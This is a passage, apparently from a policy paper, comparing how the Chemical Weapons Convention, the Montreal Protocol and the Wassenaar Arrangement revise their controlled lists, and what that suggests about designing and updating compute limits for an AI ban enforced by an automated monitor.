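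The sponsors may have picked an obscure example to avoid publishing the structure of the Salisbury agent. In *Statement by Nicola Stewart* (2019), Britain's deputy representative said that her government wanted to keep the exact nature of the agent from non-state actors, and she criticised Russia's papers for spreading such details. A public list of prohibited AI training methods would raise a similar problem. Developers would have to know what is on the list to obey it, but anyone who read an entry for a new method would learn that the method works.

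The Council met on 14 January 2019, the ninetieth day, and recommended adoption in a session of about two and a half hours. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records a decision by consensus from which Russia dissociated itself, meaning that it let the decision pass without accepting it. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) notes that one state, which it does not name, then objected within the 90 days allowed for objections. The proposal therefore had to wait for the Conference in November.

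Meanwhile, Russia had submitted a counter-proposal with five groups of chemicals and asked the Council to treat the two proposals as a "bundle". The Council declined on procedural grounds and took up the Russian text separately on 25 February. The OPCW's staff had found that four of the groups met the criteria for Schedule 1 but the fifth did not. Britain was ready to accept those four. According to a Canadian diplomat whom Sanders-Zakre cites, Russia refused to drop the fifth, and the Council voted down a draft recommending all five groups.

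That vote exposed a gap in Article XV. The staff told members that the Council had recommended rejection and started the 90-day period for objections, which meant the proposal would fail unless a state objected in time. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) argued that the Council had merely failed to recommend adoption, and that the staff had no authority to interpret the vote. Article XV has no rule for a case in which the Council makes no recommendation. A state objected in time, so the Russian proposal reached the Conference anyway. Diplomats could tolerate the ambiguity for nine months, but a monitor that waits for a signed approval or rejection needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do when the council produces neither.

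Russia, the three sponsors and the OPCW's staff negotiated over the summer, and on 24 September Russia submitted a modified proposal without the fifth group. The Conference adopted both proposals together on 27 November 2019, as Russia had wanted. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), an eyewitness report, describes the adoption as a formality that took a few seconds. No delegation asked to speak, the chair brought down the gavel once for both texts, and the delegates applauded. Members still disagreed on other matters. In the same day's session, Russia and China attacked the budget, and the United States called for a roll-call vote on it.

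The table follows the joint proposal through the procedure.

| Step | Time allowed | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states propose the change | – | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| The Council recommends adoption | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| The Conference adopts the change after an objection | Its next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
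| The Director-General notifies members | No fixed limit | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days from notice | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

Without an objection, the change could have taken effect around 11 October 2019. The objection therefore delayed it by roughly 240 days, most of them spent waiting for the annual session. A treaty that let the Conference meet specially, or vote remotely, to settle an objection could have shortened the delay by several months without taking away anyone's right to object.

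### What Russia gained and what stayed off the list

Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia dropped its opposition after the other states accepted its alternative proposal. Russia got less from this than the two parallel decisions suggest. The first two groups of chemicals it proposed already fell within the three sponsors' families, and the new schedule names them as examples of those families. Its proposal added only one further compound and a class of carbamates, which Stewart called entirely unrelated to the Salisbury agent. Russia also gained politically, because the list no longer grew only in response to an attack that others blamed on Russia. According to TASS's *Russia satisfied with consensus on Novichok chemicals within OPCW*, Shulgin told reporters that new deadly chemicals had been added to the lists for the first time since the Convention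 began.

The other states didn't need Russia's agreement to adopt the joint proposal. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2019) lists 154 participating members, so even if all of them had voted, a two-thirds majority would have taken 103 votes. The other states may have thought a rule was worth more if the accused state had accepted it than if it had been outvoted. The two-thirds rule still mattered to the talks, because it meant Russia could delay the listing but probably not prevent it.

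The criteria and the staff's evaluation also limited the trade. The final text included only groups that the staff had found to qualify, and the group that failed the test stayed out, although including it might have ended the dispute in February. One case can't prove that technical criteria restrain political bargaining, but this one supports writing the criteria down before anyone has a particular entry to defend.

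The states added no precursors, the ingredients from which chemists make the agents, so Schedule 1 still has the same four precursor entries. A factory that supplies an ingredient for a Novichok therefore comes under the rules for scheduled chemicals only if that ingredient was already on a schedule. Otherwise, the factory falls at most under the Convention's looser rules for plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

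Inspectors could not yet apply the new entries in full on 7 June 2020. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that the Convention sets no date by which a laboratory already working with a newly listed chemical must declare itself. The staff used the rules on annual declarations to work out a deadline of 2 October 2020, 717 days after the proposal. If inspectors found such work before the deadline for reporting on 2020, they were to note it without legal consequences for the country. States also had to check whether their own laws needed changing. An automated monitor wouldn't wait for annual declarations, but somebody would have to decide how it treats a training run that began lawfully and exceeds a limit that takes effect halfway through.

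Inspectors must also be able to recognise a chemical once it is listed. The OPCW keeps a database of analytical measurements for this purpose, and a group of experts checks new data before they go in. The group held its forty-fourth meeting in 2016 and its sixty-first in April 2026 (OPCW, *Report of the Sixty-First Meeting of the Validation Group*, 2026). Specialists therefore revise the detection data nearly twice a year, while the schedules seem to have stayed the same since 2020. In 2016 the group also discussed how to classify relevant chemicals that are not on the schedules (OPCW, 2016). Such preparation lets inspectors recognise a substance before diplomats agree to list it.

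### A tightening by interpretation

The Convention's permitted purposes include law enforcement, which its text doesn't define. According to CBW Events, negotiators deliberately left some terms ambiguous because they couldn't otherwise have agreed on the treaty. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a chemical that acts on the central nervous system, killing more than a hundred hostages. Governments disagreed for years about whether the law-enforcement purpose covered such chemicals. In 2003 the OPCW's scientific advisers doubted that anyone would find such a chemical with a sufficient margin of safety. By 2008 they noted that drug research was finding many new compounds that act selectively on the nervous system.

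Australia, Switzerland and the United States drafted a text, which they called an "understanding", under which spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia voted against it in the Executive Council in March 2021. Explaining the vote, Shulgin (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, argued that by choosing this title the sponsors had conceded that the text was not a decision. The Conference adopted it in December 2021 by a vote, which under its rules requires two thirds of the members present and voting.

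An amendment to the same effect would have failed, since Russia's vote against it would have defeated it. By interpreting Article II, the majority narrowed a permitted purpose in the part of the treaty that was supposed to be hardest to change, and it needed a lower threshold than an amendment requires. This tightened the ban, and many governments thought the change overdue. But two thirds of the members could use the same method to interpret a permitted purpose more broadly. Drafters of an AI ban who protect its purpose with a strict amendment rule would therefore also have to decide what majority may interpret that purpose, or the rule will protect much less than it appears to.

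### Whether the design would work for an AI monitor

An AI treaty could copy the convention's combination of a fixed ban and a changeable list, though no treaty has tried this with an automated enforcer. The main text would prohibit systems above some level of capability, however developers build them. The monitor would enforce a changeable list of computation limits and prohibited training methods.

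The general purpose criterion is useful because people can apply it to something that isn't on a list. After Salisbury, chemists identified an unlisted chemical and governments treated its use as a violation. Sanders-Zakre reports that in January 2019, more than sixteen months before the new schedule took effect, the European Union sanctioned the Russian agents it held responsible. A monitor that compares a FLOP count with a stored limit can't make that judgement, so it would let a run under the limit finish even if the run violated an AI treaty's general ban.

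People can catch such a run only if they learn of it in time. States learned of the agent used in Salisbury because it had injured people, and they could still investigate, impose sanctions and extend the list. An AI ban is supposed to stop a dangerous system before its training is finished, so discovering it afterwards may be too late.

Purpose is also a poor test for AI. Someone who fills a shell with nerve agent knows what it is for, whereas a developer might intend a harmless product and still train a dangerous system. The general rule would have to refer to capability or foreseeable risk. Chemists can test a small sample for toxicity, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, so whoever applies the rule would have to rely on a forecast.

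States could have a panel of people apply the general rule, with the power to order the monitor to stop a run that breaks no limit on the list. The panel could react to a new method within days. Its power would be almost as broad as the revision authority's, so the treaty might provide that each order lapses unless the authority adds the method to the list within a few months. The alternative is to let an AI monitor apply the general rule itself. Software would then decide, perhaps several times a day and without anyone outside noticing, the kind of question that the Conference settled in 2021 only after years of argument and a two-thirds vote.

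Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility needs less judgement to apply. It covers equipment for making Schedule 1 chemicals, and equipment for making any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. An inspector can therefore apply a quantity limit to a substance that no schedule names. An AI treaty could similarly require the monitor to halt any computing cluster above a certain size whose owner can't show what lawful work it is doing. The monitor wouldn't have to recognise the training method. This rule would interrupt some innocent users who kept poor records and miss any method that needs only a small cluster.

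Entries on the list can also be written broadly. Stewart criticised the first two Russian groups as too narrow because they would have left out closely related and highly toxic variants of the Salisbury agent. The families in the joint proposal covered many compounds that nobody was known to have made. These broad entries added little burden, as few legitimate businesses handle such chemicals, and the staff expected no significant increase in inspections even from the Russian proposals. A broad entry for an AI training method could be far more burdensome, because developers may use much the same techniques for a translation program as for a prohibited system.

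Six hundred days would also be a long time in AI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit that was right when proposed would be about six times too high when it took effect. If the computation falls sixfold each year, the limit would be about nineteen times too high. Even an undisputed change, which takes 360 days, would be about three or six times too high at those rates. States would have to propose limits for the expected date of entry into force, which would mean guessing the rate. The delay is tolerable under the chemical treaty because its general ban already covers unlisted weapons. Under a monitor that enforces only the list, developers could use a new method freely until the change took effect.

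## The Montreal Protocol: changing limits without new ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, changed its numerical limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. These changes, called adjustments, bind every party without ratification, including any that voted against them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention seem to have revised their list only once. A ban built on a computation limit would often need such adjustments, so the Protocol is a better guide than the Convention to a revision authority's routine work.

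Most of the Protocol's limits cap a country's yearly consumption of a chemical (production plus imports minus exports) at a percentage of what it consumed in a base year. The Protocol has 198 parties, practically every state in the world (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*).

### The steps of an adjustment

Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties must base an adjustment on the assessments that Article 6 requires at least every four years. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options for these assessments. A government therefore needs some expert basis for a new limit, though the parties needn't choose the figure the experts would prefer.

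The treaty's secretariat must send a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties have to make "every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote. The adjustment passes if two thirds of the parties present and voting support it, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty's official records, then notifies every party. The new limit takes effect six months after that notice unless the parties have chosen another date. The Protocol has no objection stage, whereas under the chemical treaty one objection can hold up a change until the next annual conference.

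The most recent adjustment took at least 412 days from the circulation of the proposal to the date it took effect. The proposal had to circulate six months before the meeting opened. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the parties adopted the adjustment on 9 November 2018, the notice went out on 21 December, and the change took effect on 21 June 2019.

Adjustments can also change the weight given to each chemical. The treaty multiplies each tonne by the chemical's ozone depleting potential, a measure of how much damage it does compared with a standard chemical. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6. This had little effect on what countries could use, because methyl bromide has its own limit and the new weight also applied to the base year. For chemicals that share a limit, lowering the weight of one would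 let countries use more of it. An AI treaty would need similar weights if it counted low-precision arithmetic differently from ordinary FLOP, and whoever set them could loosen the ban without changing the limit.

### Who can block an adjustment

Under the 1987 rules, an adjustment to the limits needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few industrial countries used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that the treaty first targeted, so together they could block any adjustment.

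The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities. It also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of compliance in developing ones (UNEP, *The London Amendment (1990)*). Developing countries had bargaining power because China and India had stayed out of the treaty, and growth in their use of CFCs could have cancelled the cuts made elsewhere. The fund remains part of the bargain, and in 2023 the parties agreed to put almost $1 billion into it for three years.

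Developing countries gained a veto as a group, while the largest consumers lost the veto that their share of consumption had given them. So many developing countries have since joined that they now make up about three quarters of the parties and could supply a two-thirds majority alone. The requirement for separate majorities therefore mainly protects the 50 or so other countries, about half of which can together block a change. No single country has a veto under either rule, however large its industry.

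The voting rule is in the treaty's main text, so the parties had to change it by amendment. They can't use an adjustment to change the rule for making adjustments. The chemical treaty protects its own simplified procedure in the same way.

The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to settle, but there is no case of a major power obeying a limit it had voted against.

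### New substances need an amendment

An adjustment can change the limit only for a chemical that the treaty already controls. To add or remove a chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

This distinction delayed limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). After the Protocol restricted CFCs, industry partly replaced them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer. The parties then restricted HCFCs too, and industry turned to HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. HFCs were on none of the treaty's lists, so the parties added them in October 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which entered into force on 1 January 2019. Sollberger and colleagues report that 169 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2025, nine years after its adoption. The other 29 still had no obligation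 to limit HFCs. By contrast, the 2018 adjustment bound every party 224 days after its adoption.

The parties need to ratify only once for each family of chemicals. Under the Kigali Amendment, the HFC limit for most developed countries falls to 15% of the baseline from 2036. Because HFCs are now listed, the parties could lower the limit to zero by adjustment, although this would presumably not bind countries that never accepted any limit on HFCs.

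### Whether an adjustment can loosen a limit

Article 2(9) allows "adjustments and reductions" and lets the parties decide their scope, amount and timing. The wording doesn't limit the parties to reductions, and the same majorities apply whether they tighten or loosen a limit. The 1987 text set a higher threshold for one loosening, cancelling the planned 50% cut in CFCs. This required a two-thirds vote of countries that accounted for two thirds of consumption, rather than the half required for an ordinary adjustment. The parties never used this clause, and they removed it when they replaced the 50% cut with stricter limits.

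In practice, nearly all the large changes have been tightenings. The table gives the main ones.

| Chemical and countries | Earlier limit | Later adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed countries | 50% of the 1986 level from mid-1998 (set in 1987) | Zero from 2000 (set in 1990), then zero from 1996 (set in 1992) |
| Methyl bromide, developed countries | Zero from 2010 (set in 1995) | Zero from 2005 (set in 1997) |
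| HCFCs, developing countries | Zero from 2040 (set in 1995) | Zero from 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 (set in 2007) |

The 2007 adjustment also brought forward the freeze on HCFCs in developing countries from 2016 to 2013, and it required developed countries to cut their use 75% by 2010 instead of 65%. The allowance for servicing old cooling equipment lets developing countries use an average of 2.5% of the baseline each year. The parties had promised to review it in 2025, and in July of that year delegates agreed to leave it unchanged and concluded that they didn't need a formal decision.

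The parties have used an adjustment to loosen a limit at least once. Under the 2007 schedule, developed countries had to stop using new HCFCs from 2020, except for 0.5% of the baseline to service existing refrigeration and air conditioning. The 2018 adjustment opened that allowance to three more uses: servicing fire-fighting equipment, making rocket engines, and treating burns with aerosols. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* attributes this to a finding by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel that some of these needs would continue after 2020. The 0.5% ceiling stayed the same, so this change was small. But the adjustment also went further, letting the parties permit extra production for any use they later agree is essential. Such exemptions don't have to follow the steps of Article 2(9), and they produced the largest loosening in the treaty's history.

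### Methyl bromide and the critical-use exemptions

Farmers use methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill pests in soil before planting, and fumigators use it in buildings and on stored goods. When the parties first set an end date for it, they exempted "critical agricultural uses". UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also contains the adjustments of 1997 and 1999, shows that a single decision in 1997 brought the end date forward by five years and widened the exemption by removing the word "agricultural". Flour mills and warehouses, as well as farmers, could then apply for it.

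A government applied each year for a tonnage of the gas for each crop or building use. It had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, that existing stocks wouldn't cover the need, and that it was researching substitutes. It also had to determine that losing the gas would cause a "significant market disruption". A committee of specialists under the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reviewed the application and recommended an amount, and the parties decided. The specialists had no duty to check the claim about market disruption, so that judgment was left to the applicant.

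The parties could not agree on the first exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. There they described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" and asked applicants for a plan to end them. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the amounts for developed countries in tonnes.

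| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

From 2005 to 2016, the parties approved about 60,000 tonnes for developed countries, 70% of it for the United States. Australia, Canada, the European Community, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland received the rest. The limit for developing countries fell to zero in 2015, and the parties approved much smaller exemptions for Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa. These peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016 and fell to 19 by 2023.

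In its first year, the zero limit barely reduced the supply of new gas in the United States. The country had consumed about 25,500 tonnes in the base year, 1991, so the 30% limit in 2003 and 2004 allowed roughly 7,700 tonnes. In 2005, with the limit at zero, it produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for exempt uses. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the country's exemption for the following year, although the criteria allowed new production only where stocks were insufficient. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel points out that stocks are private property, that owners may hold them for other lawful uses, and that trade needs some reserve. Those reasons explain part of the overlap between stocks and new production, but probably not all of it.

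Many applications for exemptions depended on local conditions that outsiders would have found hard to judge. The *List of Critical Uses* in the American regulations includes Californian rose nurseries that qualified because their township had reached its own safety limit on an alternative fumigant.

The committee had some protection against partiality. Members declared their interests and had to reach their recommendations by consensus. In 2024 it had 18 members, none from Canada, the only country whose application it assessed that year. But the committee depended on governments for its data, and it couldn't change its standard assumptions, such as how much gas a field needs, without the parties' approval.

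Canada was the last developed country to apply. It wanted the gas for strawberry nurseries on Prince Edward Island. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and recorded Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting, according to the Farms.com notice *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

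Methyl bromide had not disappeared when the exemptions ended. The limit has never covered fumigation for quarantine or before shipment, so countries may use any amount for those purposes without applying for an exemption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks remain. Only countries that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks, so a country's stocks drop out of the records when it stops applying. An AI treaty that required reports only from exempted laboratories would create the same gap.

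### Did the exemptions keep countries in the treaty?

Defenders of the exemptions can argue that without them, the United States would have rejected the 2005 date, broken the limit or left the treaty. American strawberry growers relied heavily on the gas and had influence in Congress. Each exemption lasted a year, so the government had to present evidence again each time. The approved amounts for developed countries fell every year until 2017, and no party left the treaty.

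The 1997 decision fits this account, since the earlier date and the wider exemption came together. But nobody can know what the United States would have done if the parties had refused its requests. The fall in tonnage doesn't settle the matter either, because better alternatives would have reduced demand anyway. Farmers in countries that switched on time also had to compete with farmers who still used the gas. The defence is still plausible here because ozone damage builds up gradually. Thousands of extra tonnes slowed the ozone layer's recovery without preventing it, and the parties could correct a generous exemption the next year.

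That condition may not hold for AI, because a smaller exemption the following year wouldn't remove a dangerous model that one exempted run had already produced. Annual exemptions that shrink over time would suit work whose risk grows with its quantity, such as training medium-sized models, but they are much less suitable for runs far above the limit.

### Limits and new substances in an AI ban

If an AI treaty copied the Protocol's distinction, states could use an adjustment to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, lower the size at which a chip cluster comes under monitoring, or bring forward a planned cut. Restricting a method outside the treaty's definition of training would require an amendment, as adding a new substance does under the Protocol. For example, if the treaty limited only training, states would have to amend it to restrict how long developers run finished models, and the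 amendment wouldn't bind countries that didn't ratify it.

The history of HFCs suggests that such cases would be common. Industry adopted HFCs because the treaty had restricted the alternatives, and a limit on training would push developers toward whatever it left out. Drafters could reduce the problem by covering more activities from the start. For example, a treaty could control the running of finished models but set the first limit too high to affect anyone. Tightening that limit later would then be an adjustment. States might refuse to sign such a treaty, though, because they would be giving future majorities power over an activity they currently have no reason to restrict.

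The Protocol's timetable is easier to copy. Its limits tighten on dates set years ahead, and the parties use adjustments to correct the schedule. If they can't agree on an adjustment, the next cut still takes effect. An AI treaty could likewise schedule yearly cuts and let states adjust their size, which avoids much of the risk of a locked timetable. If the limit had no scheduled cuts, deadlock would help whoever wants the ban to weaken.

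Without a timetable, adjustments would be too slow. After 412 days, a limit would be about three and a half times too high if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and seven and a half times too high if it is sixfold. Assessments every four years would be too infrequent, since even threefold yearly progress compounds to a factor of 81 in that time. An AI panel would have to report every few months.

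The ozone experts can also check what governments report against scientists' measurements of chemicals in the air. At the November 2025 meeting, the parties discussed emissions of the gas HFC-23 because the two sets of figures differed. Secret training runs leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so an AI panel would depend more on the monitor's records and on what developers chose to disclose.

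### Whether major powers would accept being outvoted

The United States, China and Russia all belong to a treaty that lets other countries change their obligations by vote. This is some evidence that major powers can accept such a rule, but they accepted it under favourable conditions. The chemicals were a small part of their economies, some of the companies that made CFCs could also sell the substitutes, and the parties reached consensus, so they never had to use the vote. A limit on AI could affect a country's military position and its largest companies, which would have no substitute to sell.

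A government that lost a vote under the Protocol could still ask for an exemption or leave the treaty with a year's notice, although parties must restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. It would also keep control over its domestic law. The parties' decisions on methyl bromide took effect in the United States through regulations such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), which authorised the exempt uses for 2014 and 2015. In Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA (2006), an American appeals court treated the parties' decisions on these exemptions as political commitments that American courts could not enforce. The case concerned exemptions rather than adjustments, but it shows that a major power's courts may resist letting a foreign majority make domestic law.

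An automated monitor could remove that last domestic step. Once the monitor received the new limit, it would stop a run that exceeded it in the outvoted country, even if the legislature had not acted. A state that accepts Article 2(9) might therefore reject the same words in an AI treaty. It would probably ask for a veto, or for voting power proportional to its share of the world's AI chips, much as the 1987 rule favoured large consumers of CFCs. Either arrangement would let the countries with the most to gain from a weak limit keep that limit in place.

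Governments might accept binding votes more readily if the treaty capped each change. A treaty could let two thirds of its members lower the limit by up to a factor of ten a year and require ratification for a larger cut. An outvoted government would then know in advance how far the limit could fall in a year without its consent. The cap would also slow the response to a sudden algorithmic advance, so states would have to set it well above the expected rate of progress.

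## The Wassenaar Arrangement: changing a list by consensus

Governments that fear being outvoted can insist on consensus, so that a change passes only if no member objects. The 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement have revised a common list of weapons and sensitive technologies this way since 1996. In 2013 they adopted a badly worded entry that took four years to correct, and since 2022 Russia has blocked additions that many other members want. Members could work around both problems because each applies the list through its own law, but a shared monitor would remove most of that freedom.

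### How a proposal becomes a rule

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Arrangement's Munitions List has 22 main entries for military items, and its Dual-Use List covers items with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, computers and telecommunications equipment. The United States, Russia, India, Japan and most European countries are members, but China is not.

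Members agree to control the items on the list, but no treaty obliges them to. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Each government alone decides whether to permit a particular export. One member may approve a sale that another has refused, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

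A member government proposes a change, and an Experts Group studies it and prepares a recommendation for the Plenary, where all 42 states sit. The Plenary normally meets once a year, in December. Members take all decisions by consensus and keep their deliberations confidential, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. An objection therefore stops a proposal until someone brings it back another year, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it sends the proposal to a vote.

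Each government then writes an agreed change into its own rules. The United States normally does so within a few months. In the European Union, the Commission amends a common list, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have two months to object.

According to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years. In that time, a limit on computation would become 27 times too high if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and 216 times too high if they became six times as efficient each year. If members don't agree on any changes, the old list stays in force, as it did in 2020 when meetings were cancelled because of the pandemic.

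### An error found after adoption

In December 2013 the Plenary added tools for "intrusion software" to the Dual-Use List. Advocacy groups had complained for years that such tools were helping governments violate human rights. According to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* (2021), a law firm's account of the affair, the definition covers software that evades a device's monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats its protective measures. The software must then either extract or alter data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside.

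According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the list controlled equipment and programs made specially to create, run, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself.

People who defend computers do many of the same things as people who attack them. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The definition described what the software did, not why people used it, so it covered penetration testers' tools as well as spies' tools.

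This became a public controversy on 20 May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, published a draft rule. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) stated that the new entries included penetration-testing products and proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities. It proposed requiring a licence to export them anywhere except Canada. On that reading, a researcher who privately sent a foreign company details of a flaw in its own product might have needed a licence first.

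The bureau received almost 300 comments. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) lists other products that industry feared the rule would cover, including general programming environments and self-updating antivirus software. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) was "quite troubled" by the draft and urged its readers to object. But Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling software exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The bureau published answers to 32 frequent questions, but these drew further objections.

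Even if Privacy International read the text correctly, an entry that needs 32 official explanations is a poor instruction for a machine. Licensing officials can consult such explanations and look at the facts of an application, but a monitor would apply whichever reading its engineers chose.

The United States had agreed to the entry in 2013, but it later asked the other members to eliminate the control on technology for developing intrusion software. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced this in a letter of 1 March 2016, which Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* describes. Defense Daily's *U.S. Unsuccessful In Renegotiating Wassenaar International Intrusion Software Export Controls* reported that the December 2016 Plenary ended without agreement.

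The members corrected the entry in December 2017. According to the American rule in the Federal Register (2021), they made three significant changes:

- The phrase "command and control" now described the tools more narrowly.
- The control on technology no longer applied when people exchanged it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- Products that only provide basic software updates were no longer covered.

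The technology control therefore survived with an exemption, which was less than the United States had asked for.

Four years passed between the error and the corrected list. The American draft set off the dispute 17 months after the error, and the correction came 21 months after Pritzker's letter. The United States then waited almost four more years before publishing its rule on 21 October 2021, with an added exception that allows most exports without an individual licence. After companies asked for more time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022) moved the effective date to 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Plenary adopted the original text.

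Confidential negotiations probably contributed to the mistake, since many of the people who could have spotted it did not examine the wording until after governments had adopted it. The American comment period lasted only two months. The parties to an AI treaty could hold a similar consultation before each vote on the definition, unless the change is urgent or publishing it would reveal a dangerous method.

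The faulty entry had little effect on Americans because their government didn't apply it. The EU added it to its own list soon after the 2013 Plenary, yet European security research continued. Perhaps the critics exaggerated the danger, or perhaps European officials used the entry with restraint. An automated monitor would have no such restraint unless its designers built it in.

### What Russia has blocked since 2022

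Russia has used its veto more since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Akin, claims that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to the list since the invasion. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto.

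Wassenaar members deliberate in confidence, so outsiders have no voting record to check. Even the European Commission, in a 2024 white paper, referred only to "reports" of Russian blocking. The best evidence of what Russia blocked is the controls that other members discussed at Wassenaar and later adopted on their own, including those on quantum computers and on chips with very high computing performance.

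"Consistently" is too strong, because some additions still passed. The table below draws on the short summaries that the Plenary's chair publishes each year, specifically the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the 2023, 2024 and 2025 statements.

| Plenary | New controls the chair named | Examples of other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; a type of submarine motor | Updated entries on high-performance computers and lasers |
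| 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | Clarified entries on sonar, optical sensors and encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing | Clarified entries on directed energy weapons and a chipmaking material |
| 2025 | None | Updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes; removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems |

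The latest Plenary with published results met on 3 and 4 December 2025. Its chair reported updates, clarifications and removals of existing controls but named no new ones. The next Plenary was due in December 2026.

Several recent changes loosened the list. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that after decisions in the international regimes, the EU raised one general power threshold for industrial lasers from 1 to 2 kilowatts. It also stopped controlling rechargeable battery cells that store between 350 and 500 watt-hours per kilogram.

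Members may find it easier to agree to loosen controls than to add them, because loosening helps exporters in every member country, while a new control costs some exporters sales. Many of the loosenings may also have been sensible, since the 2025 chair said the removed items had no military significance. In an AI ban, however, a procedure that made it easier to loosen the rules than to tighten them would weaken the definition of what is banned, even if each change looked reasonable.

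The other members can't remove Russia because, according to CSIS, the Arrangement has no mechanism for expulsion and any attempt would need the agreement of all 42 states, including Russia.

### Controls outside the Arrangement

In February 2024 France imposed its own controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway had introduced new controls of their own by early October.

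The United States connected some of these national lists through a rule of 6 September 2024. CSIS describes its central provision as an exception that lets exporters ship to countries with equivalent controls without applying for individual licences. By then, Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced similar controls. They qualified for exceptions across 24 technologies, although not every country qualified for each one. A country that copies the controls therefore gets easier access to American technology. Because the United States writes the exception, it has much more influence over who qualifies than over a Wassenaar decision.

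Article 17(1) of the EU's export control regulation lets the Commission amend the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted, including as members of the international regimes. If Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar, the Commission apparently had no commitment to follow. The white paper proposed that EU governments confirm such commitments even though the Arrangement hadn't adopted them.

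They did so on 23 May 2025. On 8 September the Commission adopted an update that placed these items in a new "500 series" of EU-only entries. The wording of Article 17(1) stayed the same, but a new way of satisfying it let the list grow without Wassenaar consensus. A majority that couldn't amend the text relied on a new interpretation of it, as happened with the chemical treaty's law-enforcement clause.

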